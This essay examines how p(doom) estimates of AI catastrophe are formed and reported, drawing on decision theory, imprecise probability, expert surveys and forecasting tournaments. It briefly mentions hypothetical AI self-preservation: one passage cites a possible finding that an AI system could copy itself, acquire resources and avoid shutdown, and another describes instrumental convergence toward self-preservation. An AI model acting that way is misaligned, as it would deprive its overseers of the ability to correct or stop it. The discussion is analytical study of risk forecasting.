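A p(doom) of 10% could resemble either coin, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Keynes thought that people could compare the weight of two arguments only in a limited range of cases, so a second number for weight would often be no easier to give. He returned to the idea in the 1930s when he wrote about investors, and *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) points to a footnote where he explained that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable". Academics who call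 an AI catastrophe very uncertain can be making the same distinction, though listeners may think they are dismissing the risk.

### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, the economist Daniel Ellsberg turned the complaint into a test of Savage's theory. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player bets on the color of one ball drawn from the urn, choosing first between bets A and B, then between C and D.

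| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer A to B, and D to C. Each choice is easy to understand, because A wins on exactly 30 balls and D on exactly 60, while the number of winning balls for B and C is unknown. But no single set of probabilities fits both choices. Someone who prefers A to B must think red is more likely than black, while preferring D to C requires thinking black or yellow is more likely than red or yellow, which means black is more likely than red.

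One of Savage's conditions rules out the pattern. If two bets pay the same when a yellow ball comes up, that payoff shouldn't affect the choice between them. A and B both pay nothing on yellow, and C and D both pay $100, so a person who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Ellsberg reported that Savage himself broke the rule when tested and wanted to stand by his choices.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, answered that the usual choices are a mistake. Suppose the player tosses a fair coin and takes A on heads and D on tails. A red ball then wins if the coin landed heads, and a black or yellow ball wins if it landed tails, so her chance of winning is 50% whichever ball is drawn. The chance is also 50% for every ball if she takes B on heads and C on tails. The two plans are therefore equally good, yet someone who prefers A to B and D to C should apparently prefer the first.

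Defenders of the usual choices reply that the coin makes the plans equal by cancelling out the unknown proportion, and that a player choosing between A and B without a coin is still exposed to that proportion. I find this more persuasive as a description of what players want than as proof that they are right to want it.

The urn is also much simpler than AI risk, because everyone knows which colours are in it. In *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, a blogger writing as Violet Hour describes a harder case. A person sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, what is in a deck, or even what a card game is. She could assign probabilities to her muddled ideas of what might happen next and act on them, but she would do better to ask what everyone is playing. Violet Hour concludes that explicit probabilities help only once a person's picture of the situation is good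 enough, and doubts that most forecasts of when AGI will arrive meet that standard. This is a good reason to keep asking questions, but people who must decide before they understand the situation still need some way to choose.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Imprecise probability is the formal middle position between giving one number and giving none. It represents a belief as a set of probabilities, often a range. For Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is exactly 1/3, and the chance of black is anything from 0 to 2/3. The usual choices, A over B and D over C, therefore make sense for a cautious player who compares bets by their worst case. She prefers A because it wins a third of the time and B might never win. She prefers D because it wins two thirds of the time and C might win only a third of the time.

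Ranges can also express Keynes's idea of weight. *Imprecise probability and the measurement of Keynes's 'Weight of arguments'* (Peden, 2018) defends the philosopher Henry Kyburg's proposal to measure the weight of evidence by how imprecise the resulting probability is. Scott Aaronson's range of 5% to 50% for AI catastrophe is similar in spirit. Some alignment researchers have gone further. A reader's comment on *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* points to infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator that uses sets of probability distributions to study learning when the truth may lie outside every hypothesis the learner has considered.

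The main difficulty with a range of probabilities is knowing how to act on it. The philosopher Adam Elga argued this point with two bets in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Suppose someone's range for AGI by 2040 runs from 10% to 80%. The first bet loses her $10 if AGI arrives by then and wins her $15 if it doesn't. The second wins her $15 if AGI arrives by then and loses her $10 if it doesn't. She knows she will be offered both bets, one right after the other. Taking both guarantees her $5.

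At 80%, the first bet has an expected value of 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 15 = −$5. At 10%, the second has an expected value of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × (−10) = −$7.50. Her range includes both probabilities, so a rule that lets her refuse any bet with a negative expected value somewhere in her range lets her refuse both and give up a guaranteed $5. Someone with a single credence never refuses both, because the first bet is worth taking at any credence below 60% and the second at any credence above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking.

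One reply is that she should plan ahead. She knows that both bets are coming and that taking both beats taking neither, so she can rule out refusing both. Elga objected that her refusal of the first bet is irrelevant to her decision about the second. After refusing the first, she has the same evidence and the same money at stake as someone who was offered only the second bet, and that person is free to refuse it.

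Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered in 2014 that Elga demands too much of rational choice, and that people who hold ranges of probabilities can still make reasonable sequences of decisions. Sarah Moss compared such a person to someone in a moral dilemma, who may act on one view and then change her mind. Also, a person who refuses both bets loses no money, unlike the victim of a Dutch book.

These replies make ranges a defensible way to describe what people believe, but the practical problem remains because people need an extra rule to act on a range. If someone's p(doom) runs from 0.01% to 50%, an expensive precaution looks essential at one end of the range and wasteful at the other.

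### Does training explain the divide?

Few researchers form their habits by reading Elga. A simpler explanation is that they learn them at university, where machine learning courses teach that numbers come from data. People who take those courses are then reluctant to give a probability of extinction.

The courses do teach something like this. A student trains a program to recognise pictures, then tests it on 10,000 pictures that it hasn't seen. If it gets 300 wrong, its held-out error rate is 3%. The student also learns how far to trust the 3%. For n test pictures drawn at random, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives:

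P(measured and true error rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

With 10,000 pictures and a gap ε of two percentage points, the limit is 2e^(−8), or about 0.07%. This is a frequency, meaning that if the student drew test sets repeatedly, at most about 7 in 10,000 would give an estimate that far off. The guarantee no longer holds if the program later meets pictures of a different kind. A forecast of extinction has no test set, and it concerns systems that may differ greatly from any that people have tested.

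But machine learning has a strong Bayesian tradition too, in which researchers start with probabilities for their hypotheses and update them as data come in. Judea Pearl won his Turing Award partly for work in that tradition, yet he spoke of the danger from AI without giving a number.

Vaden Masrani is an even clearer counterexample. He did research on Bayesian methods in machine learning and wrote, in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, "I ain't no frequentist!" In the same essay, he rejects credences that aren't constrained by real or simulated data. He criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who started from experts' view that AI has roughly a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines another expert announcing 0.00001% with equal confidence, and says that listeners would learn nothing from the exchange because anyone can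 make up and defend any number this way.

Critical rationalists such as Masrani follow the philosopher Karl Popper in thinking that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism. Instead of weighing probabilities, Masrani proposes inventing as many options as possible, criticising each one, and choosing the one that survives best. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that a president who puts the army on alert when an alien craft approaches must be judging probabilities. Masrani replies that the president only has to reject the plans that advisers can show to be bad. Using this method, Masrani concluded that people should act on the danger from AI, because the case for doing nothing had not survived criticism from Alexander and others.

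Ben Chugg, who hosts a podcast with Masrani, made a related complaint about longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously to what people should do now. Chugg objected to comparing invented numbers with numbers that come from data as if they were equally trustworthy.

Both are right that a number without reasons is not an argument. But a forecaster who explains the reasons for a figure gives critics something to criticize, and the expert who announced 0.00001% would have to explain that figure too. Criticism may also fail to rule out either of two options before a decision is due. It is hard to see how anyone could then choose between a costly precaution and a cheap one without some idea of how likely the danger is.

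People who worry about AI aren't all Bayesians either. In *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma*, a 2023 dialogue between two alignment researchers, one speaker defends frequentism and blames the dispute on earlier years spent among Bayesian machine learning researchers. The other thinks the field is on track to build something that kills everyone, but agrees that Bayesian methods work badly in practice. They end by jointly stating that Bayesianism strictly applies only with unlimited computation. Training evidently turned the first speaker away from Bayesianism, the opposite of what the simple explanation predicts.

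Researchers seem to pick up the habit of giving numbers more from their community than from their academic training. Ramsey's argument, for example, reached AI safety researchers through the community. The LessWrong tutorial *Dutch Books and Decision Theory* teaches it with the example of a man whose credence is 0.3 that he can finish his eggnog and 0.75 that he will pass out first, and who therefore loses five cents to a friend.

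In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms and keeps its shared ways of producing knowledge. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce one another. They open with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads the forums and goes on to build language models at a company, a path they say closely resembles real ones. She studies computer science, so she could have attended the same lectures on error rates as a classmate who would never state a p(doom).

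Ahmed and colleagues described the safety community in depth but not its rivals, so their study can't explain why other researchers refuse to give probabilities. The community's teaching of numerical thinking is well documented, but it is hard to tell how much of the habit comes from that teaching and how much from attracting people who already think that way. The idea that machine learning courses make people refuse is conjecture, and Masrani and Pearl are evidence against any simple version of it. A proper test would survey many researchers about their statistical training, their ties to the safety community and their p(doom), and record who declined to answer.

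Another explanation is institutional. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside academia, leaving behind academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. In a 2026 essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, compared science to a court. Courts throw out rumours that a sensible person would take into account, and science also has strict rules about which arguments people may use. Cotra thinks these rules are useful because they help people with very different starting opinions agree, but the process is slow. For example, Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, some eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus.

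On Cotra's account, a scientist could privately assign a probability to an outcome and still leave it out of a scientific report, just as a judge may believe a rumour that the jury never hears. This would explain why Yoshua Bengio gave a probability in an interview but not in the report he chaired.

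## What happens when large groups are asked for a number?

Anonymous surveys let researchers give a probability without defending it in public. Organisers have collected such figures from thousands of AI researchers since 2016, and from smaller panels of forecasters. The median (middle) answer has ranged from about 0.1% to about 50%. Some of that spread is real disagreement about AI, but much of the rest comes from who answered, which outcome the organisers named and how people had to write down their number.

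### The 2026 expert panel

The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel and regularly surveys its AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions.

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. That would mean over 800 million deaths, but it is less severe than extinction. The question also leaves out futures in which everyone survives but has no say.

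Panel members answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
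|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high in the rapid scenario. To get a single figure from the table, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. A reader who accepted both medians for 2100 and treated the two scenarios as the only possibilities would get 6% if they thought them equally likely (0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10%), or 9.2% if they were 90% sure of rapid progress.

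In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten people into taking precautions before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

Most of the panel thinks smaller disasters are likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In earlier exercises, superforecasters gave much lower odds of extinction than AI experts did, but these answers suggest they don't think AI is harmless.

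### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the best-known survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts, a Berkeley group that studies the future of AI. In October 2023 the group wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, offering $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

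Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The basic version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One variant added "within the next 100 years", and the other replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
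|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have the same median and mean as the respondents to the basic question. A journalist could truthfully report either "AI researchers say 5%" or "AI researchers say 16%", but neither figure would show how much the researchers disagree. On every version of the question, at least 41% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher.

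People who got the third version gave higher answers than those asked about AI advances in general. This is odd, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Nobody saw more than one version, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the versions were assigned at random, so the groups should hold much the same views. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the danger easier to imagine, or perhaps some people took the loss of control as given and estimated only the chance that extinction would follow. Adding a deadline of a hundred years didn't change the median.

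Many researchers who gave high numbers were also optimistic overall. About 68% of the researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

A larger survey seemed to find the reverse. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers, mostly about their attitudes. Karanam reported the team's answer in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". But the team asked researchers what one thing about AI most worried them, whereas AI Impacts asked for a probability. Someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still name disinformation as their main worry, because disinformation is already happening. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% of respondents thought the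 spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

Four in ten of the London researchers said companies and laboratories shouldn't develop AI as quickly as possible, while 29% wanted them to (Tech Brew, 2025). In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only about 35% preferred slower progress. Answers to such questions depend too much on wording for the difference between these figures to show how far opinion moved. Wanting a slowdown also doesn't reveal a person's p(doom), since someone who puts it at 2% might favour a slowdown that someone at 20% opposes.

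Some survey organisers have stopped asking for a number. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a survey of American national security professionals. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous AI, partly funded the survey. A majority of respondents judged the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe to be at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. This comparison resembles Yoshua Bengio's argument from a 1% threshold. The answers show what respondents think about policy, but two people who tolerate very different risks could give the same answer.

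### Months of argument, little movement

Survey respondents spend perhaps a minute on each question. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know what would happen if people spent months on the questions and had to listen to each other. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the risks from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other causes. They forecast alone at first, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, and finally in mixed teams that exchanged written arguments. The institute offered prizes for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy.

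At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Neither group had moved far towards the other's view, and neither has been clearly more accurate on the short-term questions that have since been resolved.

The 2026 panel also estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Its experts gave 10% even assuming rapid AI progress, which is lower than the 12% by 2100 that the AI experts of 2022 gave without assuming anything about progress. The two panels probably contain different kinds of expert, since AI advanced enormously in between and the same people would be unlikely to have become less worried. The institute had recruited for the 2022 tournament partly through organisations that work on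 existential risk.

In 2023 the institute tried again with a much smaller group. It had 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, spend eight weeks trying to find out why they disagreed. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The organisers found little evidence that either side had ignored or misunderstood the other's arguments. The two groups also had broadly similar expectations for the next few years. They disagreed about what would happen after that and about which assumptions to start from. The sceptics started from how rarely anything comes close to ending humanity and how slowly societies change, and wanted strong evidence before expecting anything different. The concerned group thought history was a poor guide to machines more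 capable than people.

Disagreements of this sort are hard to settle by talking. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. A clever argument won't move her that far if she has mostly heard it before. The participants also looked for events before 2030 that ought to change their minds. One of the best was a finding by independent testers that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

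The groups were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Many sceptics evidently thought AI might go very badly but doubted that it would end humanity this century.

### Do the unworried know the arguments?

The people in that collaboration knew the arguments well by the end, but most AI researchers may not. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, asking how well they knew various technical terms and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

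The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that users can always switch off a badly behaved AI, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other group saw advanced AI as something closer to a new species and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

The first cluster knew less about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it, while just 2% were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems will pursue sub-goals such as self-preservation whatever their final aims are. The abstract's figure, that only 21% had heard of the term, doesn't fit the detailed results. The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat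 less than the others about machine learning's more technical concepts.

Field concludes that communication about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. But the correlation could also arise because people who already fear the danger have more reason to read about it than people who think it is silly. Field's comparison with safety researchers is also weak, because they made up only about 9% of the sample, or roughly ten people, most of whom had attended the same Cambridge fellowship.

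The AI Impacts results suggest that knowing the subject makes less difference among AI researchers generally. Grace (2025), defending the survey in *FAQ*, reports that people who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same 5% median as everyone else. Those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or slightly higher numbers. So learning about instrumental convergence might make some researchers more worried, but it would probably not raise their estimates to the concerned forecasters' 20%.

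Field's respondents were also less divided than the two clusters imply. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These shares add up to about 120%, so roughly a fifth of the sample or more must have agreed with both statements. Someone who thinks the risk is 2% and keeps hearing estimates of 50% could reasonably hold both views.

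### Who answers, and who joins the field

The widest differences between surveys come from whom the organisers asked. Before a public event on AI existential risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a version of the basic AI Impacts question. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are presumably more worried than most. But the Harvard question also added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and came more than two years later, so the audience's worry may not explain the whole gap.

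| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard event audience, reported 2026 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |
| 59 people at a summit of safety community leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
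| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The AI Impacts survey is less exposed to this problem because its organisers wrote to nearly everyone at the chosen venues. But 85% of the researchers they contacted didn't answer. In the worst case, where all of those people would have put the risk below 5%, only about 8% of the researchers contacted would put it at 5% or more.

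Grace gives good reasons to think the truth is far from that. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most recipients couldn't have known extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so the question didn't drive many people away. Only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which limits how many could have been safety researchers. The strongest evidence is the 5% median among people who had barely considered the subject, since worry about AI can't have drawn them to the survey.

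That check can't detect everyone who stayed away out of disapproval. When Grace's team asked non-respondents to the 2024 survey for their reasons, only 12 answered, too few to support any estimate. Two of them feared what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down or less attention to present-day harms. In the 2023 survey, most demographic groups took part at similar rates, according to the published journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. However, researchers who did their undergraduate degrees in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the risk, which suggests that the survey understated researchers' worry.

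Even a survey with a perfect response rate would measure only the opinions of people who chose to work on AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in a 2024 essay that this self-selection inflates the estimates. They said people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear it will end the world are more likely to go into AI safety. They added that people find very small probabilities hard to judge and tend to overestimate them.

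The first of these points is convincing for safety researchers. If someone joined the field because they thought the risk was 20%, their answer of 20% is little evidence of how studying AI changes people's views. The point is less clear for machine learning as a whole. Someone convinced that AI will kill everyone has a good reason not to build it, so the most frightened people may never publish at the conferences that AI Impacts drew its names from. Those who do publish there have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI going well. Even Timothy Gowers, who has no such stake, avoided reading about the subject, and an AI researcher has more to lose by looking into it.

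Academic caution could also lower the numbers. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), whose author attended an October 2026 meeting run by the safety non-profit FAR.AI, says that academics have been wary of speculating about the future. It traces this to the "AI winters", when the field was known for promising too much. Researchers who learned not to promise impressive machines may be equally reluctant to predict dangerous ones. In 2023 the AI Impacts respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, and that forecast has already proved far too slow. If they misjudged the pace of progress, and if faster progress is more dangerous, as the 2026 panel believed, their estimates of the risk were probably too low.

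These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has measured most of them, so there is no more evidence for halving every expert's number to allow for self-selection than for doubling it.

### How the question changes the answer

AI researchers' answers also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

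The format of the answer had a similar effect. When the team named a year and asked for a probability, the respondents' combined forecast for tasks reached a 50% chance after 34 years. When the team named a probability and asked for a year, it reached 50% after 17 years.

Something similar may have happened with extinction. In a separate question, respondents assumed that machines able to do every task would exist, and divided 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of the worst. The mean for the worst outcome was 9%, compared with 14–19% on the three questions about extinction alone. That assumption should raise the risk, if anything. People probably assigned less to the worst outcome because they had to leave room for four others, though the median was still 5%.

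The most extreme example comes from Ezra Karger and colleagues, who ran the 2022 tournament and also surveyed American college graduates. The graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between two ways of asking, as Grace and colleagues confirm. An estimate a million times smaller than 5%, for example, would be 1 in 20 million. Commentators often describe the result by saying that the public's estimates fall sharply once people see the odds of other rare events.

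But the group with the tiny estimates saw examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and according to Grace, Karger's team also had them answer in the form "1-in-X" instead of as a percentage. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from the examples and how much from the format. The examples may have helped people think about small probabilities, or they may have suggested that the right answer was small, leading people who weren't sure to give a number similar to one they had just read.

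Grace doubts that the AI researchers' 5% is a clumsy way of expressing a tiny risk. A person who thought the chance was 0.0001% and felt they had to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. And if 5% meant far less than 1%, it is hard to see what the many people who answered 10% or 50% meant. Grace also knows of no other study that has found an effect this large.

The tournament gives another reason for doubt. Superforecasters are used to small probabilities, and they had months to lower their estimates if they had come to think the danger was as unlikely as being struck by lightning. Their median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, about 76,000 times higher than 1 in 20 million.

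## Is an estimate such as 10% falsely precise?

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence warrants. An estimate of 10.37% for the chance of an AI catastrophe would plainly be falsely precise. Most people who give a p(doom) use round numbers, but critics object to those too. They think the evidence is too weak to tell 10% from 1% or 0.01%, so even "about 10%" is too precise.

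### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the fullest version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability only by counting past cases, deducing the figure from a theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from past cases, and their choice of reference class might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Political forecasters have more trouble choosing a reference class. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, gives the example of Greece leaving the euro, which a forecaster could compare with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed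 many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody can tell from these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people would lose control of it.

A common answer is that every event is unique in some way, depending on how one defines the reference class. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) make this point in a chapter on forecasting one-off political events. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they think AI extinction is much less like any past case than a country leaving a currency union would be.

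A good theory can replace past cases as the basis for an estimate. In one Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two in three, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one after another, for a hidden jewel. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids partly because they understand the physics. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a set of calculations of how much computing power AGI would need, which assume that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, the calculations don't show whether people could control AGI.

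The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They cite the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on a chart, a difference of at least a hundredfold. The participants' written reasons contained few quantitative models. Some participants wondered whether an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and wipe people out by accident, or whether it would look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

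A better model would still leave some guesswork. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that anyone estimating such a risk has to allow for errors in the estimate. No model can calculate the chance that it is wrong, so a forecaster who follows Bostrom's advice always has to use judgement to estimate that chance.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to these particular estimates and to their use in public policy, where they think governments owe people a justification. They describe experts turning vague fears into exact-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They don't object to probabilities for unique events in principle, or to forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise.

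The argument shows that a sceptic need not accept someone else's 10%, but not that people can do without such judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is a claim about probabilities in a field where they find the evidence too thin to support any. A reader pointed out in the comments that uncertainty applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that judging which of two risks is larger takes less evidence than putting a number on either, but they would still need some evidence.

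Critics repeated the charge more bluntly after Hubinger's post. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and said that it rests on the speaker's reputation instead of data. She also argued that averaging many experts' numbers only combines baseless figures into one. Shendruk is right that p(doom) isn't a statistic, but she, like some headlines, wrongly gave Hubinger's ten-year deadline as 2030.

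Harford worried that even an accurate number can leave out what matters. He retold a story about planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Their forecast may have been perfect, but they hadn't considered that the demand might be for laptops and game consoles. Similarly, two people could agree on a p(doom) of 10% without having thought about how the catastrophe would happen or what might prevent it.

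### Are words any more modest?

Scott Alexander defended estimates such as 10% in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, an essay that Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with. He starts from the fact that nobody minds words like "unlikely". People are very unlikely to reach Pluto by 2050, and also very unlikely to reach the Andromeda galaxy, but the second would require overturning known physics. Expressing such differences in words takes more and more phrases, and listeners have to guess what each one means. Percentages can express them on a scale with about a hundred steps.

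Calling a danger "unlikely" is still an estimate, and such words can even exaggerate the danger. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2014) discusses the word "remote" in American intelligence reports. If "remote" covers everything from 0 to 10%, with no part of the range more likely than another, a reader should treat it as 5%. That would be far too high for many of the dangers analysts call remote, which might have a chance of one in a million.

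Still, a scale with a hundred steps is more informative than a coarser one only if people can reliably tell the steps apart. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

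The team graded each forecast with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The team then rounded each forecast to the midpoint of a wider range and graded it again. With three ranges, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. If the exact numbers had added only noise to "low", "medium" and "high", rounding should not have made the scores worse.

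| Forecasts rounded to | Average rise in error, all forecasters | Average rise in error, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ranges, roughly "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 562% |
| 3 ranges, like low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| 7 equal ranges, from "remote" to "almost certain" | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| The 7 unequal ranges in official US guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The superforecasters' losses look enormous partly because their errors were already so small. A forecast of 5% for something that doesn't happen scores 0.0025. If forecasts are rounded to only two ranges, it becomes 25% and scores 0.0625, which is 25 times worse. Replacing a typical forecaster's numbers with seven well-chosen words lost very little accuracy.

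The results are less clear at the low end of the scale, which includes Hinton's 10% and the median AI researcher's 5%. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, the average error for forecasters as a whole rose by 3.4%, but the median error fell slightly. With a logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved both the average and the median. Superforecasters' average error rose by 86% on the Brier score. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which runs a project to forecast mass atrocities, that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. The published figures clearly support this claim for superforecasters, but it is doubtful for everyone else.

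There are good reasons not to apply even the superforecasters' result to AI extinction. The forecasters made these predictions an average of 76 days before each question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that their data can't show what happens over several years. The results held for both the shorter and the longer horizons in the tournament, but all were short compared with a century. The forecasters could also learn from their mistakes, since every question had an answer that judges could record.

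The study therefore refutes the general claim that numbers based on judgement can't be more informative than words, but it doesn't settle whether this claim is true of p(doom). Friedman and colleagues also found that about three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, even though forecasters could choose any percentage. Someone who says "10%" was therefore probably choosing between 5, 10, 15 and 20.

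### What makes a number more than a guess

Alexander also gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, who might say that a president has a 17% chance of being impeached. That number is useful in ways that 38% isn't. The team is well calibrated, other good forecasters would arrive at something similar, and the number rises or falls sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on it would do better than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander thinks it would be perverse to refuse to call such a number a probability.

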